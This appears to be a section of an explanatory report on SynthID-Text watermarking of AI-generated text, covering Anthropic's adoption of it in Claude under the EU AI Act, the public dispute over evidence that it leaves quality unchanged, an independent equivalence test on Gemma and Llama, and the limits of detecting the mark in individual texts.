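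The largest measured drop in detection of SynthID-Text comes from a Meta team presenting its own watermark. In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) had a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model draft eight tokens at a time for a 9-billion-parameter one. They compared watermarks at settings that left equal variety between answers, and allowed one false alarm per thousand texts. They detected SynthID-Text in 89% of 200-token answers without speculative sampling, and in 50% with speculative sampling that preserved the acceptance rate. Detection of TextSeal2 fell from 91% to 89%.

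The loss was so large because each run yielded only 2.74 tokens on average, and the last token of each run did not come from the draft. These last tokens made up 37% of the text. Most were replacements, which the fast version chooses with a second key. In a similar test of another watermark, Sander and colleagues found that the last tokens scored below chance under the draft's key. A replacement is a token that the draft did not choose, so it tends to score poorly under that key and cancel some of the evidence from the accepted tokens.

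TextSeal2 avoids the second key. It builds on Gumbel sampling, which works like a race in which each candidate token covers a random distance at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish is chosen. When the draft's race ends, the losers' remaining distances follow the same distribution as new random numbers. The software can therefore use those distances in a second race to decide where to stop accepting draft tokens and which token to write there, without distorting the text. The detector needs only one score per token. The number of tokens per run stayed the same to within about 0.05.

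Sander and colleagues also tried the alternative of running the acceptance test on watermarked distributions, as Google's high-detectability version does. With their own reconstruction of textGrain, OpenAI's watermark, this raised the share of 200-token answers detected from 67% to 84% but yielded 5% fewer tokens per run.

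## How outside researchers and commentators judged the evidence

Reactions to the Nature paper in October 2024 were mostly about watermarking in general. Scott Aaronson hoped that other companies would follow Google. Andrew Jenks and Bruce MacCormack of C2PA, a coalition behind a standard for recording where digital files come from, welcomed the release. The computer scientist Soheil Feizi cautioned that nearly deterministic text, such as factual answers and code, is hard to watermark.

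The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text*, thought Google's version "looks pretty good" because it could be detected in as few as 200 tokens. The Columbia Journalism Review described the release as a widely appreciated step towards accountability. Neither judgement depends on the Gemini ratings. Outsiders could test the detection claims with the public code, but they had only Google's summary of the ratings.

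### Claude's watermark and the evidence for it

A European law revived the dispute over the ratings in August 2026. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) explain in *Watermarking* that, from 2 August, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act required providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. A voluntary Code of Practice, which about 190 organizations signed, adds that free-form text longer than 200 tokens should carry an imperceptible watermark.

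Anthropic announced that new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text, which users could not turn off. The company applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit its use by region. In its post of 14 August, Anthropic said the method has no "practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's outputs".

The post cites three pieces of evidence. Anthropic's internal testing found no effect on content, creativity or readability, Google's live test found no significant difference in Gemini's ratings, and raters in a side-by-side study "saw no difference in quality". Only the internal testing concerned Claude, and Anthropic gave no figures for it. The post also slightly overstates the side-by-side result, since Google's raters showed no significant preference but could still have had a small one. Google's experiment had become the main published evidence for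 another company's product, which used a different model, key and software.

### Gruber's objection and the replies

The technology writer John Gruber attacked text watermarking in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026). He accepts that a model may trade some quality for speed or cost, because he benefits from both, but he accepts no loss for a watermark that does nothing for him. He also called the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data "absolutely worthless" as a test of quality. He would not press thumbs-down if a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been the better word.

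That criticism is partly right. Ratings don't measure small differences in wording well, although they would probably have exposed a serious fault. Gruber went further and argued that the watermark makes text worse by definition, because it sometimes lowers the chance of the model's best word. He overlooks the seeds that raise that chance. Sean Goedecke, in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, gives the example of a model that gives "overcast" an 80% chance and "grey" a 20% chance. Readers get "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark.

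Gruber describes the method as using secret "green" and "red" word lists, with the model slightly more likely to pick green words. That is how the other family of watermarks works, which does change the average probabilities. A commenter on Aaronson's blog traced the confusion to an explainer that Gruber had recommended. Google's own wording probably added to the confusion. In a passage Gruber quotes from its website, Google says that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores", which is true for any one seed but leaves out that the adjustments average to zero across seeds.

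Aaronson answered in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that the watermark has no original document to spoil, because the software draws each text from a probability distribution over possible texts. He sees no inherent trade-off between watermarking and quality. His main technical reservation is that people can remove the mark with a little extra work. Aaronson is not a neutral judge, since the method developed from his own proposal, but the mathematics supports him on the average quality of single answers.

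Gruber acknowledged in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026) that models choose words at random. But he argued that ordinary randomness is there to improve the prose, while a watermark's randomness serves another purpose and so probably makes the prose slightly worse. He thought a lossless watermark was possible but "highly unlikely", and expected the companies to show examples if they had one. However, the purpose of a random number does not affect how often each word appears. A few examples would not settle the question either, because two answers from the same model differ even without a watermark. Settling it would take many pairs of answers and judges who did not know which answer was watermarked.

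Gruber also cited Anthropic's statement that code carries less of the watermark, and argued that good prose is just as exact as code. But the watermark is weaker in code only because there is seldom more than one likely next token, and an equally predictable essay would carry almost no watermark either.

Some of the disagreement had little to do with measured quality, so no experiment with ratings could resolve it. Gruber would object to a secret mark even if it did not reduce quality, because only the company can check for it. Dan Moren of Six Colors replied that a language model generates text but does not write, so there is no writing to pervert. Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* made a similar point. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* took Gruber's side and accused AI companies of treating words as interchangeable.

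The watermark's defenders sometimes overstated the evidence too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI blog, thought most of the anger came from distrust of Anthropic and from people not knowing that outputs are already random. He also wrote that Google "ran extensive experiments to prove it is costless". The live test could not prove that, because failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. His argument is stronger where it relies on the mathematics.

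### The cost of similar answers

In *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, Keyvan (2026) objected that the mathematical guarantee covers one response at a time, but people often press "retry" or ask for several versions. He quoted the Nature paper's supplement, where Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that greater similarity between responses "could lower the overall quality" of a system that generates many answers and keeps the best one.

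The effect can be large. Suppose an answer begins with a choice between A, with probability 0.6, and B, with probability 0.4. Without a watermark, two answers to the same prompt make different choices 48% of the time. Applying the one-round formula 30 times lowers this to about 3%. If only answers that begin with A succeed, a single attempt succeeds 60% of the time on average, whether the attempts are independent or the key settles the choice completely. But ten independent attempts all fail about one time in 10,000, while ten attempts all fail for 40% of keys if the key settles the choice.

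Real answers contain many choices and soon diverge, so the loss will usually be smaller. Keyvan cites an informal trial by the consultant Natzir Turrado, who gave a watermarked open model the same travel-writing prompt five times and got four nearly identical openings. Five answers are too few to measure the effect, but the result fits the theory. Keyvan also notes that some users repeat a question to see whether the answers agree. When the answers are all watermarked with the same key, agreement is weaker evidence that the model is confident.

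### An independent test with limits set in advance

The most careful outside assessment of the quality evidence is *Watermarks Without Verification* (September 2026), by Alexander Nemecek, Vipin Chaudhary and Erman Ayday of Case Western Reserve University. They object that Google ran the live comparison itself, reported only aggregate results, and gave outsiders no way to validate them. They add that the comparison covered only the non-distortionary configuration, for which equal quality "holds by construction". This last objection is less serious than it sounds, because the live test also checked the production software.

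The three researchers then ran their own test of the public method, using the open-source toolkit MarkLLM and two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated a watermarked answer and an unwatermarked one from the same random seed, plus a second unwatermarked answer from a different seed. The second unwatermarked answer was a control, showing how much two answers differ without a watermark. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten samples per problem in each group.

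An AI judge compared the prose answers in unlabeled pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. A third model measured perplexity. The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Limit set in advance | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity | ±5% | −0.3% (−2.2 to +1.6) | −0.3% (−2.7 to +2.3) |
| Win rate of watermarked prose | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.501 (0.484 to 0.518) | 0.515 (0.490 to 0.540) |
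| Working programs, watermarked / unwatermarked | none | 61.8% / 61.4% | 60.7% / 63.8% |
| Difference in working programs | ±5 points | +0.4 (−1.4 to +2.1) | −3.1 (excludes zero, runs just past −5) |

All the prose results, including their intervals, fell within the limits. On Llama, perplexity differed more between the two unwatermarked runs (1.5%) than between watermarked and unwatermarked text. Unlike the published Gemini result, these intervals give an upper bound on the average difference.

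The prose test also has weaknesses. A model judged the pairs and rated most of them as ties. If a tie counts as half a win, many ties pull the win rate towards 0.5 and make the limits easier to meet. With 70% ties, for example, an overall rate of 0.55 would mean that one side won two thirds of the decided pairs. All the prompts were in English, and nobody compared several answers to the same question.

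### Why Llama wrote fewer working programs

On code, Gemma passed the equivalence test and Llama did not. The researchers describe the Llama result as "at most a three-point effect", but 3.1 points is their best estimate, and their interval extends to a loss of slightly more than five points.

The theorem predicts no loss on average over all possible keys. The experiment seems to have used the same keys throughout, so its result may be consistent with the theorem.

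The ten samples per problem protect against this less than ten independent samples would. All ten start from the same prompt and share seeds until their wording diverges, so they may amount to little more than one independent sample.

The Gemma intervals fit this explanation. The interval for watermarked against unwatermarked programs is 3.5 points wide, and the interval for the two unwatermarked runs is 1.4. If ten watermarked samples carry about as much information as one ordinary sample, the first interval should be about 2.3 times as wide as the second, and it is 2.5 times as wide. The researchers' method therefore seems to allow for repetition within a problem. If it also did so for Llama, a gap of 3.1 points is about three standard errors from zero, which luck with individual problems would rarely produce.

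The interval does not account for luck shared by all the problems. Prompts to a chat model usually end with the same formatting, so the first token of every answer may depend on the same seed. As an invented example, suppose Llama normally opened half its answers with an explanation, of which 67% worked, and half with code, of which 60.6% worked. The overall rate would be 63.8%. A key that made nearly every answer open with code would lower it to about 60.6%, almost exactly the observed figure. One repeated choice could therefore be enough to explain the drop, and stock phrases of code that recur across problems could add to the effect.

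The toolkit may also have a software fault that makes it depart from the published algorithm in a way that hurts Llama and not Gemma. Repeating the test with a few dozen keys would help show whether the key or the software caused the gap. The gap should vary around zero if the key caused it, but persist if the software did.

In a product, a key that happened to work badly with a common Python pattern could still affect every customer writing Python. Varying the keys would spread the risk.

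The same outputs support Feizi's 2024 caution. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the researchers' detector scored 0.78 and 0.82 on prose, but only 0.55 and 0.57 on code. Between 25% and 31% of the programs had identical text with and without the watermark, and most programs were short. The three researchers conclude that the main problem with watermarked code is that the provider cannot detect it, and that users' fears about quality were largely exaggerated. Their data support this for Gemma, but less clearly for Llama.

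### From the public code to Claude and Gemini

A test of the public method cannot show what Claude or Gemini does, because the companies choose settings that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic says its watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which suggests that it uses the non-distortionary configuration. The company does not say how many competitors are in each match, how many rounds there are or how often the keys change.

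The post's account of code is ambiguous too. It says the watermark "isn't applied" where a different term would break a program. This could describe the ordinary effect of low entropy, or it could mean that Claude's software switches the watermark off below some entropy threshold. A threshold would protect code from a key that happened to favor the wrong term, but it would make the watermark harder to detect. *Watermarks Without Verification* calls for companies to disclose such settings and argues that this would reveal nothing about the key.

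Access has improved somewhat since that paper appeared, when Anthropic was still planning its detector. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is now in private preview, and regulators, journalists, independent researchers, educational organizations and some others can apply to use it. The watermark covers current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and many older ones, back to Claude Opus 3. Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings.

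A detector shows whether a text carries the watermark, but to judge the watermark's effect on quality, researchers would need answers from the same Claude model with it on and off. Neither Anthropic nor Google has released such pairs from its product.

Gruber quotes Google as saying that it watermarks text from the Gemini app and web experience. Mowshowitz includes the model Gemini 3.7 Flash among those watermarked and says Google has had a public detector for more than two years. Others describe much narrower access to detection. In June 2025, Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess reported in *Google’s SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* that only early testers on a waitlist could use Google's newly announced detector, and Aaronson complained in 2026 that Google had heavily restricted detection. The code Google released publicly in 2024 cannot detect Gemini's watermark without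 Gemini's key.

Aaronson's hope that others would follow has partly come true. He recalls that OpenAI, where he devised his scheme in 2022, decided against using it mainly because it feared customers would leave for a competitor that didn't watermark its text. In a support document that Gruber quotes, OpenAI now says it aims to extend its marking to text.

### Guarantees for individual texts

Delbianco and colleagues, writing in October 2026, accept that users' feedback was not significantly worse in the live test. They question what people can responsibly conclude from a detector about a single document. A student accused of using AI cannot work out from a detector's good average performance on a benchmark how likely it is to be wrong about an essay like theirs.

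They propose comparing each new text with two reference collections, one of texts known to carry the watermark and one of texts known not to. The operator sets one limit on how often the detector attributes the watermark to an unmarked text and another on how often it rules the watermark out for a marked one. With 999 unmarked reference texts and a 1% limit on false attribution, for example, the detector can report the watermark as "supported" only if at most nine of those texts score at least as high as the new one. If the new text fits both collections, or neither, the verdict is "inconclusive".

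The error limits hold whatever the shape of the score distribution, but only if the new text resembles the reference texts. They might not apply to a heavily edited essay, or to one in a language missing from the reference texts. They also limit only the long-run share of errors, so any particular verdict could still be wrong. Even a correct positive verdict would not establish who wrote the text, because Claude also marks text that it translates or substantially rewrites.

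Many short texts would probably be inconclusive. The Code of Practice requires a watermark on texts longer than 200 tokens, but at that length the plain detector in *Watermarks Without Verification* found only 39% of watermarked prose from either Gemma or Llama, with false alarms held at 1%. At 400 tokens it found 59% for Gemma and 56% for Llama. Google's trained detector might do better, but Delbianco and colleagues found in a simulation that texts of around 200 tokens can be too short for a firm verdict after ordinary editing.
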